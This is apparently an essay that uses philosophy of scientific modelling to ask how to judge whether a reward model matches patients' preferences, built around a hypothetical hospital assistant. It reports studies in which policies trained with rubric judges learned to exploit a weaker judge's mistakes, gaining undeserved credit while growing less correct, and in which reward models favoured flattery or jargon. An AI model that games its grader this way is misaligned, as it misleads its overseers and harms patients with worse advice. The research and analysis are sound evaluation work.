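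The AI-written rubrics did about as well as the doctors', but only when the AI could see a reference answer. Expert knowledge seems to matter more than who writes the rubric. A generic rubric for all questions, with criteria such as "is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating worked best. Adding up weighted scores for each criterion worked less well, and the researchers call fixed weights brittle. This is some evidence for treating a rubric as a guide to judgement rather than a replacement for it.

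However, HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, so these policies were trained on the same kind of scoring that the test used. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test answers. If the policy learned to exploit faults in GPT-4o-mini's grading, its test scores could have risen without its answers improving.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults. They trained a similar policy on about 12,500 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the judges' verdicts against a panel of three leading language models not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

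At regular intervals, the researchers examined the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with the stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. HealthBench scores peaked at 0.293 under the weaker judge and then lost a quarter of the gain. Under the stronger judge, they were still rising at the end of training, when they reached 0.316.

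### What a checklist leaves out

Using a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the policy trained with that judge with answers from the original policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but it preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them.

The panel found that training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

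Rubrics mostly reward including things, probably because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. HealthBench's rubrics, which doctors wrote, put less weight on inclusion, at 76.1%. Of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter* used, about 30% described content to avoid.

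Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the balance of the rubrics would fix the problem, and they had the resources for only one training run per setting. On single criteria, the panel agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, but they did not check its judgments of overall quality against experts, so doctors might not have preferred the original policy as often as the panel did. Still, the same three language models reversed their verdict when they judged without the rubrics, which is hard to explain if the rubrics captured everything that affected the models' judgments of quality.

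The loss could be worse for tact, because a checklist turns one judgement of similarity into several tests of identity. Suppose the criteria are that an answer acknowledges the patient's worry, doesn't blame her and offers a next step. A patient writes that her husband died after mixing his tablets, and asks whether hers are safe. An answer that expresses sympathy, assigns no blame and recommends a pharmacist meets every criterion, even if it begins "Great question!" A nurse who wrote "I'm so sorry. Don't take any more until we've spoken; I'll ring you now" might fail the first criterion because she didn't mention the worry.

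A stricter judge could make this mistake more often. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, in about a third of the wrongly credited criteria, the judge treated something the answer only implied as if the answer had stated it. That is clearly a fault when the criterion is a warning about a drug, since a patient may miss a hint, but tact often means leaving things unsaid.

The hospital's developers could use a rubric for the warnings and ask nurses to compare whole answers for tact. After each round of training, they could show the nurses pairs of old and new answers without the rubric or any indication of which is which. If the rubric favours the new answers and the nurses favour the old ones, the nurses can try to say what is wrong with the new ones, and the developers can add a criterion for it.

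## Whether a reward model scores answers for the right reasons

The hospital's reward model may rank answer C last because C's source is invented or merely because C is short, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Suppose the developers test two scoring programs on 200 pairs of answers. One program adds a point for each correct piece of advice, and the other adds a point for every hundred words. If the accurate answer is also the longer one in every pair, both programs score it higher in all 200. Their rankings differ only when the accurate answer is shorter, such as an accurate answer of 80 words paired with a wrong one of 300.

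More test pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. The developers need pairs in which the longer answer is wrong, and a few may not be enough to reveal the problem. If the wrong answer were longer in 20 of the 200 pairs, the word-counting program would still be right 90% of the time, which looks like a good result.

### What it takes to share a mechanism

A patient and a reward model can't have the same mechanism in every detail, since the patient's involves a brain and the reward model's is arithmetic. Khosrowi suggests that mechanisms are often best compared by similarity at some level of abstraction. He adds that this similarity may itself consist of partial identity, where some components are the same in both.

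Whether a reward model scores answers for the same reasons as patients depends largely on how much detail we use to describe those reasons. Both may follow the rule that an invented source makes an answer worse. But a careful patient looks the article up, while a reward model without access to a library can only judge the citation by how it reads, so it can miss an invented citation that reads well.

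For models that predict the effects of interventions, such as handing out bed nets, Khosrowi asks for identity in the relevant parts of the mechanism. Training an assistant is also an intervention, because it changes the answers and can separate features that used to go together. Weisberg's how-possibly score left out the reward model's bad reason for marking down invented sources, but leaving it out is safe only while answers with invented sources are also short.

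The developers therefore need to know which features of an answer would change its score if only those features changed, and whether the same changes would also change patients' opinions of the answer. This is still a fairly abstract level of description, since they don't need to know how the arithmetic changes the score.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test is to edit one feature of an answer and compare the scores before and after. The developers supply a question, an answer and an editing instruction such as "add technical terms", and get back the change in score.

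Holding everything else fixed is hard, though. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length and number of paragraphs as separate biases, but most edits that lengthen an answer also add paragraphs. A language model usually does the editing and may also correct typos and polish the prose.

The RATE method corrects for unwanted polishing by rewriting the answer twice. Suppose the original answer scores 2.0 and a version with added jargon scores 2.9. The language model then rewrites the jargon version in plain words, and this version scores 2.6. If the language model polished both rewritten versions equally, the jargon added 2.9 - 2.6 = 0.3 points, not 2.9 - 2.0 = 0.9.

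In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used this method to study length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature and asked three people which answer in each pair they preferred. They then compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same preference data.

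On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each human verdict is based on only three votes, but noise alone would probably not push it above 50%.

A strong preference for a superficial feature isn't necessarily a fault. The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but they disagreed with people on only 12.6% of these pairs, because people liked the lists too. With flattery, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs, so they must have preferred it in different pairs. A developer who compared only the overall rates would have missed this disagreement.

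The researchers also tested three general language models that people use to judge answers. The models chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The training data may partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 recorded comparisons, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Across the five features in the edited pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and -0.12 for people's. Training seems to have turned weak patterns in the data into strong preferences in the reward models. People who use technical terms, for example, may also tend to give better advice. The edited pairs separate the effect of the terms from that of the advice, which recorded choices mix together.

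The study covered only single questions in English, and its artificial edits may not resemble the ways in which real answers differ.

### Corrections that go too far

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. They took recorded comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the answer that people had rejected, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting it. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more often than people did, so the extra training made them favour these features too rarely.

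The same thing seems to have happened with length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that responds to correctness should prefer each correct version to the incorrect answer equally often.

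An older reward model did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy. The model resembles the word-counting program in the hospital example, because it would look competent on any test whose correct answers happened to be long.

Several newer reward models did the opposite and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Patients may well prefer the shorter of two correct answers, so some penalty for length can be right. But the penalty shouldn't outweigh correctness, unless the rewriting introduced mistakes of its own.

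Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models tended to prefer a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A reward model like this would penalise a hospital's assistant for admitting doubt about whether two drugs are safe together.

### Testing a proposed reason

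Researchers can only use edits to test features that somebody has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's scores. Given two answers and which one the reward model scored higher, the language model suggests behaviours that might explain the gap, such as naming a specific side effect. The method then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposed reason passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

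Across three reward models, the reasons proposed by GPT-4o passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. He and colleagues then trained smaller language models on the results of such tests, and the reasons proposed by the best of these passed 41% to 48% of the time. Some improvement was to be expected, since the researchers had trained the smaller models on the same kind of test they used to evaluate them.

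So more than half of the proposed reasons failed even in the best case. Clumsy edits may account for some of these failures, but developers who read two answers and guess why one scored higher should expect to be wrong often. A behaviour could also pass while explaining only a small part of the score gap, because the test measures only the direction of the change.

### Scoring every one-word answer

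Developers can also look for surprising scores without proposing any reasons for them. For *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, researchers had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and each of these models had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The result is a complete ranking, from the highest score to the lowest.

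Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One had "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the other put "freedom" above "love". The lowest-scoring tokens were mainly slurs and words for violence in one model, and fragments of computer code in the other.

Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary names for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these names appear disproportionately in training examples that people rejected as unsafe. If so, the models learned to mark down any mention of a group instead of hostility towards it. An answer that mentioned a patient's ethnicity for a good medical reason could lose points.

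More common words also tended to score higher. This held for all ten models when the question asked for "the best thing ever". Some of the effect arises because positive words are common. After the researchers controlled for emotional tone, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

To compare the models' rankings with people's, the researchers used Kendall's τ. If there are no ties and two rankings put a share p of all pairs in the same order, then:

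τ = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1

The average τ between a reward model and people was 0.29, which corresponds to agreement on about 65% of pairs. Between two reward models it was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. The reward models therefore have something in common that they don't share with people. However, part of the gap may come from the set-up, because the people were volunteers on a website who saw pictures and answered a slightly different question.

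Some of what the reward models have in common may come from the language models they were built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) extends the exhaustive method and supports this explanation with new reward models trained under controlled conditions. If the explanation is right, the hospital could collect perfect preference data and still end up with extraneous features in its reward model.

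Exhaustive scoring covers only one-word answers, but patients want longer ones, and a reward model may treat a word differently in a paragraph. The method can't be extended far, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. One model gave "LOVE" about 4.6 on its own and about 9.0 between pairs of asterisks, a common way to mark bold text. These extremes show that a score can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens with ordinary answers.

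### Looking inside the reward model

Before it produces a score, a reward model turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to length. They averaged the activations for wordy answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. Call the result p. To remove length from the activations h of any answer, they calculated:

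h_new = h - (p·h)p

Here p·h means multiplying the matching entries of p and h and adding the results. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (5, 2) for wordy answers and (1, 2) for concise ones. The difference is (4, 0), so p is (1, 0). An answer's activations of (4, 3) then become (0, 3). If the score is half the first activation plus the second, it falls from 5 to 3.

If changing a reward model's activations closes the gap in scores between wordy and concise answers, that is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers have seen the scores respond to the change. The method reduced biases related to length, expressions of doubt and an answer's position in a list, without significantly reducing accuracy on RewardBench 2. After the researchers removed the direction for doubt, the models preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hesitant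 answers on questions they had got wrong, which is roughly what one would want.

The method did not work well for flattery, or for the reward models' preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that such features are so entangled with signs of real quality that no single direction captures them. Even when the method appears to work, removing "length" can also remove some credit for thoroughness if wordy answers are more thorough.

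Sparse autoencoders search for many directions at once, and nobody has to choose a feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes in a model's activations and learns to rebuild them from a long list of directions, using only a few for each answer:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ...

Each d is a direction, and each f measures how active that direction is in a given answer. Most f's are zero. The output is a list of unnamed candidate features, which researchers usually name by reading the answers in which each is most active. He et al. cite two recent studies that use this method on reward models.

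The feature names are the weak point, because a feature that is active in scolding answers might respond to scolding or just to the word "you". The rebuilt activations are also approximate, so they may leave out the part that affects the score. And a long list of features will contain some that match by chance. If 10,000 features had nothing to do with tact, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still link about 500 of them to it.

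Chance correlations are a known problem in research that compares how networks organise information. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss the claim that large networks come to organise information in increasingly similar ways. They cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that chance correlations increase with model size, and report that many of the apparent similarities disappeared once Gröger and colleagues corrected for this. A feature in a reward model may also match its name only by chance, so the name is only a hypothesis until someone switches the feature off and the scores change as they should if the name is right.

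### Do the parts of a network stand for anything?

Suppose the developers find a feature that lowers the score whenever an answer cites an invented source. Philosophers disagree about whether such a feature represents anything in the target. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, separates two meanings of "representation". In the functional sense, a pattern of activity is a representation if it helps the system do its job. In the relational sense, a representation stands for something else, as Schelling's coins stand for residents.

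Duede accepts that a trained network as a whole represents its target in the relational sense, because people interpret its inputs and outputs as states of the target. He denies that there is good reason to think the same of its inner parts. In a simple regression equation, nearly every term has a meaning, such as the effect of a person's age. By contrast, physicists have modelled flowing liquids on a grid in discrete time steps, and the model reproduces large-scale flow even though liquids contain no grid. Duede thinks scientists are justified in treating deep networks only as highly idealised models, like the liquid model.

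One of Duede's examples is a network that recognises eagles. A map of the pixels that matter most may highlight the beak and the white head, which suggests that the network has learned the parts of an eagle. But networks often rely on accidental clues, such as the blurred backgrounds of wildlife photographs, and it is hard to tell when they do. Duede also points out that training the same network again can change what every unit responds to, which makes it less likely that individual units have fixed meanings.

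Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, is more optimistic. On his account, a system understands some property of a target if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if it describes the data more briefly than a full list would and predicts better than chance. Freeborn argues that deep networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of fragments that are each reliable in some area but often don't correspond to the target's natural variables. He leaves language models for separate treatment, because we would first have to ask whether they understand language and then whether that lets them understand the world.

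The two views are closer than they look, since neither predicts that a network's inner parts will line up neatly with the parts of its target. If Freeborn is right and his account extends to reward models, the hospital shouldn't expect to find a single feature for invented sources. It might find one that works for heart drugs and another for skin creams, with some topics covered by neither. The developers should therefore repeat their edits in every area of medicine that the assistant covers.

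### Invented or just unfamiliar

Landau and Keren argue that correlation can't determine what an internal state represents, drawing on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and sometimes also when she sees a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and misrepresents the horse, but the correlations fit equally well with the claim that it represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and so misrepresents nothing.

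The hospital could face the same problem. Suppose a feature in its reward model is active for both invented articles and real articles in obscure journals. The feature might represent "invented" and misclassify the real articles, or it might represent "unfamiliar" without error, in which case the reward model has the wrong mechanism.

One response draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which what a state represents depends on its role in the system's success. A state can acquire this role through learning as well as evolution. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers need to identify the internal states that carry content, explain how these lead to success or failure at a task, and trace how the rest of the system uses them.

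A reward model succeeds in training by predicting recorded choices. If the people who made those choices seldom looked articles up and mostly rejected sources that sounded unfamiliar, the feature helped the model succeed by tracking unfamiliarity. On Shea's account, that would be a reason to say that the feature represents unfamiliarity, whatever the developers call it.

The developers can investigate this without choosing a theory of representation. They could write four versions of the same answer, changing only the citation, and compare the scores:

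| | Well-known journal | Obscure journal |
|---|---|---|
| Real article | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Invented article | 2.8 | 1.0 |

In this made-up result, inventing the article lowers the score by 0.2 points, and moving it to an obscure journal lowers the score by 1.8. If most invented articles in the test data came from obscure journals and most real ones from well-known journals, the reward model would have seemed good at spotting invented articles. But an assistant trained on it would score higher for citing an invented article in a famous journal than a real article in an obscure one.

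## How to decide which relation a feature needs

The hospital's developers have to decide what counts as a match before they test whether a feature of their reward model matches patients' preferences. If they require an exact match for the length penalty, every reward model will fail. If they accept a near match on whether a source exists, a model that gives high scores to convincing fake sources may pass.

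They also have to decide before they see the results, or they could call any error rate near enough.

### Sharing features as the general relation

Weisberg tried to explain similarity through shared features. Khosrowi proposes to reverse that account and treat similarity as one way to share a feature. On his pluralist version, models succeed because they share the right features with their targets, whether through similarity, identity, closeness, isomorphism or possibly other relations.

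We can still use Weisberg's formula when we compare each feature by whatever relation suits it, but the result then measures how much the model and its target share, not how similar they are. For example, the same sum can include an exact match on invented sources and a close match on length.

The kind of feature suggests a default relation. Khosrowi tentatively pairs categorical features with identity, quantitative ones with closeness, qualitative ones with similarity, and complex structures with isomorphism. The modeller can then tighten, loosen or replace the default, depending on the type of model and their goal. One model can therefore stand in several relations to its target at once. A simulated stock market might share part of its mechanism exactly with a real one, while its traders' learning speeds are only close to those of real traders.

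Khosrowi hopes that this pluralism will reconcile the philosophers who favour similarity with those who favour structure. Each camp could work out when its own relation is the right one, instead of claiming it for every model. But saying that a model shares features with its target then explains very little until somebody names the relation for each feature and gives a reason for choosing it.

### Predicting how much, or only which way

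Khosrowi's clearest example of a goal determining which relation is needed comes from social science. Suppose an education ministry wants to know how smaller classes would affect exam results. Removing one pupil from a class actually raises the average result by 0.4 points, so cutting classes from 30 to 20 adds 4 points. A structural equation model that estimates the effect at 0.2 points per pupil predicts a gain of 2 points. The ministry would pay for the change only if it added at least 3 points, so the error leads it to reject a policy it would have wanted.

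So for predictions of this sort, Khosrowi asks for accurate parameters in each equation as well as the right mechanism.

A qualitative causal model of the same schools only has to be right about whether each main cause raises or lowers results. It should show that smaller classes raise them and inexperienced teachers lower them, but it doesn't need to estimate the 0.4.

Signs alone are not enough when causes have opposite effects, though. If smaller classes raise results by 4 points but also force the ministry to hire many new teachers, whose inexperience lowers results by 5 points, results fall by 1 point overall. A model that gets only the two signs right can't show whether the total is a gain or a loss.

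Developers can ask either type of question about a reward model. To find out whether flattery raises or lowers scores, they need only the sign of its effect. But if they use the scores to choose between a flattering answer that leaves out a side effect and a plain answer that includes it, they also need the sizes of the effects to be right, because the penalty for the omission has to be larger than the bonus for flattery. Training an assistant involves a huge number of such trade-offs, so the use of a reward model is much more like that of the structural equation model.

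### Can only the particular case decide?

According to Khosrowi, Teller argues in *Twilight of the perfect model model* (2001) that the particular case determines in which respects a model must be similar to its target, and how similar it must be.

The relation a feature needs can depend on how answers are delivered, even when the type of model, the goal and the feature are the same. Suppose developers at two hospitals train the same type of reward model to rank answers, and both check length. One hospital shows its answers on a screen, where an extra sentence does little harm. The other sends them as text messages and cuts them off after 500 characters, which often removes the warnings. For the second hospital, length is categorical, because an answer either fits or loses its ending.

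A defender of general rules could answer that it is also a general rule that any hard limit turns a quantity into a category. Teller's supporters could reply that nobody would have thought to apply that rule without looking at how this hospital sends its answers, and that the next hospital will differ in some other way.

Khosrowi grants that context matters but denies that it is all that matters. Researchers who use structural equation models to predict the size of an effect face the same demands whether they study class sizes, bed nets, or a drug whose effects vary between patients. They work out that the mechanism has to match by drawing on general theory, their knowledge of the type of model, and their goal, rather than on anything specific to class sizes.

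He therefore suggests using general considerations to narrow down what counts as a shared feature, and the details of the case to settle the rest where they can. These details include how much harm would follow from acting on a wrong prediction. He leaves open how much each would contribute.

This seems a fair compromise on the choice of relation, but it helps much less with setting thresholds. The hospital's developers can learn from it that they should compare length penalties by closeness, but not whether an error of 0.02 or 0.2 is too large. Khosrowi admits that pluralism does little to solve this problem, especially when people have no good theory of the target.

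Modellers are left with trial and error. They find out which matches were good enough by seeing which models work, and can explain the success only afterwards. That may be tolerable for a simulated stock market, but in a hospital the developers would have to run the trials with pharmacists, who would review the answers before any patient saw them.

### Adequate for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, starts from the job instead of the match. She judges a model by whether it is adequate for a purpose, and gives two definitions:

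- A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it in that instance achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose.

Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often fail for other changes in the climate. But hurricane forecasters need a model that is very likely to correctly predict whether the sea will pass a dangerous level whenever they use it in the usual way. A hospital that trains an assistant on a reward model needs the same kind of reliability.

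On Parker's view, a model has to suit its users, their method and the circumstances as well as its target. A very accurate model can fail to explain anything if its equations are too complex for its users. In one of her examples, planners comparing water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of the century needed a model that ran fast enough to test many policies within a five-year programme. Similarly, a reward model that matched patients perfectly but took a minute to score each answer would need almost two years to score a million answers one at a time.

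Parker also points out that evaluators often can't judge the parts of a model separately, because errors can cancel. Suppose patients would take off 0.2 points per hundred words and add 1 point for a useful warning, while the reward model takes off 0.6 and adds 1.2. A 50-word warning then gains 1 - 0.1 = 0.9 points by the patients' values and 1.2 - 0.3 = 0.9 by the model's. The model values this warning correctly, although its length penalty is three times the patients'.

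A developer who checked only the length penalty would reject a model that works. But the errors cancel only for warnings of that length. A 200-word warning is worth 0.6 points to patients but adds nothing to the reward model's score, so an assistant trained with that reward model might drop the more complicated warnings. Relying on errors to cancel is risky when training can change the answers.

A judgment that a model is good enough for one purpose may not hold for another. As an example of judging models by purpose, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference abstract, describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. Similarly, a reward model could be good enough to pick the best of ten drafts but not for training.

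The most direct way to test whether a model is adequate is to try it on a sample of the uses that matter. Sometimes that is impossible or too dangerous. For example, scientists shouldn't wait for a nuclear accident to find out whether a model of drifting radioactive material works. They can test it on other materials in other places, but they then have to ask whether the differences matter. Hospitals face the same difficulty with rare, dangerous advice. In such cases, someone who accepts Parker's view can use shared features as evidence about the uses that nobody can safely try.

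Parker leaves open whether a theory could link types of purpose, method and user to the properties that make a model adequate. She mentions Weisberg's analysis as a possible first step, and Khosrowi's pairings look like another.

Judging by purpose is harder when nobody knows the purpose yet. In *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, Bokulich and Parker (2021) regard data as representations that should, too, be judged by their fitness for particular purposes. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that this can be a poor way to evaluate data when different people produce and use them. Her example comes from software for studying microbes.

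Preference data can have the same problem. Suppose a company pays people to compare everyday chatbot answers, and the hospital later trains its reward model on their choices. The company couldn't have checked whether the data suited medical advice, but it could have recorded whether the people looked up the cited sources. That record would help the hospital and anyone else who used the data.

### Reading a model with a key

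Litmus paper turns red in acid, whatever colour the acid is. The paper is informative because people know a rule that links its colour to acidity. A reward score is informative in a similar way. A score of 3 does not resemble a patient's approval, but someone who knows how to read it can learn something about what patients would choose.

Frigg and Nguyen build such rules into their account of representation, which they call DEKI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name stands for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. With litmus paper, the steps would go as follows:

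1. Denotation: the strip stands for the liquid in the beaker.
2. Exemplification: the strip is red and draws attention to its redness. It is also rectangular, but nobody is meant to notice that.
3. Keying-up: a key links red to acid.
4. Imputation: the user concludes that the liquid is acidic.

If the liquid really is acidic, the representation is accurate. If not, it is a misrepresentation.

Keys also help with idealised models. Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, imagine planning a film stunt in which a car jumps across the half-open Tower Bridge. The planner's model is a perfect sphere that leaves a sloping plane and flies through a vacuum. If the bridge has length l and each half rises at an angle α, the sphere needs a speed of at least:

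v = √(gl(1 - cos α)/sin 2α)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 60-metre bridge and an angle of 30 degrees, the answer is about 9.5 metres per second, or 34 km/h.

If the key translates this into "a car needs exactly 34 km/h", the claim is false because air slows a real car, but if the key translates it into "more than 34 km/h", the claim is true. The philosopher James Nguyen argued in 2020 that idealised models can be accurate in this way, because they distort their targets but don't misrepresent them if people interpret the models properly.

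This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every idealisation is an error. But a key can also make a claim true by making it weak. Suppose someone measured the angle wrongly and it is really 60 degrees, so even the sphere would need 66 km/h. "More than 34 km/h" is still true, but a driver who added 10 km/h for safety would still be too slow and would fall into the Thames. The planner needs a claim that is both true and close to the truth.

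The same thing happens with the reward model, whose key is the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula translates a score gap of 2 into the claim that patients will prefer A to B 88% of the time. If they do so 84% of the time, someone still has to decide whether 88% is close enough. With the key, scores don't need to resemble approval, but the claims it produces still have to stand in some relation to the facts.

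Keys are less flexible in training than in interpretation, because the training algorithm has a key built in. Suppose a programming mistake reverses every score, so that A, B and C get -3, -1 and 0. A person could still read these scores correctly with the key "lower is better". But the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, so it would train the assistant to give answer C, with its invented source. The developers would have to flip the signs before training.

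The encyclopedia also reports Jared Millson and Mark Risjord's objection that DEKI can't separate justified inferences from unjustified ones. Someone could write a key that translates high scores into "patients will live longer", and nothing in the four steps would show that this is a bad inference. So the developers need evidence for their key, such as a comparison of its predictions with patients' choices.

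### Doing without a deeper explanation

Mauricio Suárez doubts that there is any deeper relation. On his deflationary account, a model represents a target only if it points its users to the target, which he calls representational force, and lets them draw specific inferences about it. He refuses to explain these necessary conditions further. He compares his account with deflationary theories of truth, on which saying "it is true that snow is white" adds little to saying "snow is white".

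A reward score fits this view because it points developers to what patients want and lets them infer that patients would prefer A to C. The score doesn't need to resemble what patients want. But the philosopher Gabriele Contessa objects that the account doesn't explain how people generate such inferences. Developers have a practical version of this complaint. They want to know whether the inference will hold for answers nobody has written yet, and they can't learn that from a list of past inferences.

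Khalifa, Millson and Risjord also explain representation through inference, but they require the inferences to have a scientific justification. The conclusion must answer a relevant question about the target and follow from the model, and the inference must be undefeated. People must also have interpreted the model appropriately and taken its values from measurements of the target.

Even someone who starts from inference may need to compare features to find out which inferences are safe. For example, the developers might infer from answer C's low score that the reward model can detect invented sources. Their test with four versions of the citation undermines this inference, because the journal affected the score far more than the invention did. They ran that test to find out whether the model and the patients share a reason, which is a comparison of features.

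Khosrowi thinks his pluralism fits the spirit of Suárez's account of what representation is. He disagrees with deflationists about what makes a representation successful, because he believes philosophers can state general constraints on the features that models and targets must share. The hospital's case supports him at least in part, because another hospital could also require an exact match on invented sources and allow a tolerance for length, even if it had to change the numbers.

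### Relations and tests for the hospital's reward model

The table below applies Khosrowi's account to reward models, which he does not discuss. The tests and examples of failure go beyond his claims. The table assumes that the target is patients' considered preferences and that the hospital will use the scores for training.

| Feature | Relation required | Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
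| Whether a cited source exists | Identity | Check a fresh sample of the trained assistant's citations, counting both kinds of error | An invented article scores as well as a real one |
| Points taken off for length | Closeness, within a tolerance based on acceptable loss | Edit only the length, and compare the change in score with patients' judgements | The assistant pads its answers or cuts useful warnings |
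| Predicted share of patients who prefer an answer | Closeness, above all near the point where a decision changes | Compare predictions near that point with patients' choices | Answers that need a pharmacist go out unchecked |
| Tact | Similarity | Ask nurses to compare whole answers without a rubric | Answers use all the right phrases and still hurt |
| Order of the answers to a question | Sameness of order | Count how many pairs the scores put in the right order | A worse answer gets a higher score than a better one |
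| Spacing between the answers | Sameness of order and of the ratios between gaps | Ask patients to compare batches of answers from different policies | Average scores rise while the answers get worse |
| Reason for marking down invented sources | Partial identity: the same rule, applied by different means | Change only the citation | An invented article in a famous journal beats a real one in an obscure journal |

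A different purpose can override these defaults. If a pharmacist checks every citation before an answer goes out, the hospital can accept a low error rate instead of insisting on identity. With 500 citations a day, a reward model that misjudges 1% of them would leave the pharmacist about five mistakes to catch. If the hospital only wants to block insults, it can replace the judgement of tact with a fixed list of banned words and require the model to reject every answer that contains one.

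The spacing between scores doesn't matter if the developers only pick the best of several drafts. If they use the model once, to sort an archive of old answers, they can ignore why it ranks the answers as it does, as long as the ranking is correct. No assistant will learn from those scores. If they later decided to train an assistant on the same model's scores, they would have to check what the scores are based on.

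A model's purpose can even justify deliberately misrepresenting the target. Parker notes that modellers sometimes do this, for example by leaving out a process to see how much it contributes. The hospital might give -20 to any answer that tells a patient to double her dose, although patients would value it at 0. This is a huge error by the standard of closeness, but it makes the assistant less likely to give the answer. The developers have no reason to correct it unless the penalty also applies to answers for patients whose doctor really has doubled the dose.

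## From single features to a verdict on the whole model

Suppose the hospital's reward model is tested one feature at a time and passes most of the tests, but not all. The developers still have to decide whether to use it. Weisberg's formula adds up the results, which assumes that how much each feature counts doesn't depend on how the model does on the others.

### Errors that cancel

Wendy Parker challenged this assumption with a case in which a model meant to predict a quantity C underestimates one contribution to C and overestimates another by about as much. The table gives an invented example of two streams that supply a lake, with their flow in litres per second.

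| | Truth | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stream | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| Second stream | 40 | 50 | 38 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Suppose a stream's flow counts as shared if the model's value is within 5% of the target's, and the total counts as shared if it is within 3%. Model 1 then shares only the total and scores 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.20 with equal weights. Model 2 shares both streams but not the total, and scores 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.50. Model 2 scores higher, but a modeller who wants the total should use model 1.

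If the prediction itself is the main standard, as Weisberg holds, the total should have a high weight. With a weight of 10 for the total, model 1 scores 0.71 and model 2 scores 0.09. This weighting picks the better predictor as long as the streams keep flowing at the same rates. If a dry summer halves the first stream, the true total falls to 70. Model 1 predicts 75 when its own figure for that stream is halved, and model 2 predicts 66.5, which is closer.

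He also concedes that modellers must sometimes weigh features together. They could drop the assumption of independent weights, or combine closely linked features into a compound feature with its own weight. But they would need to know which features to combine.

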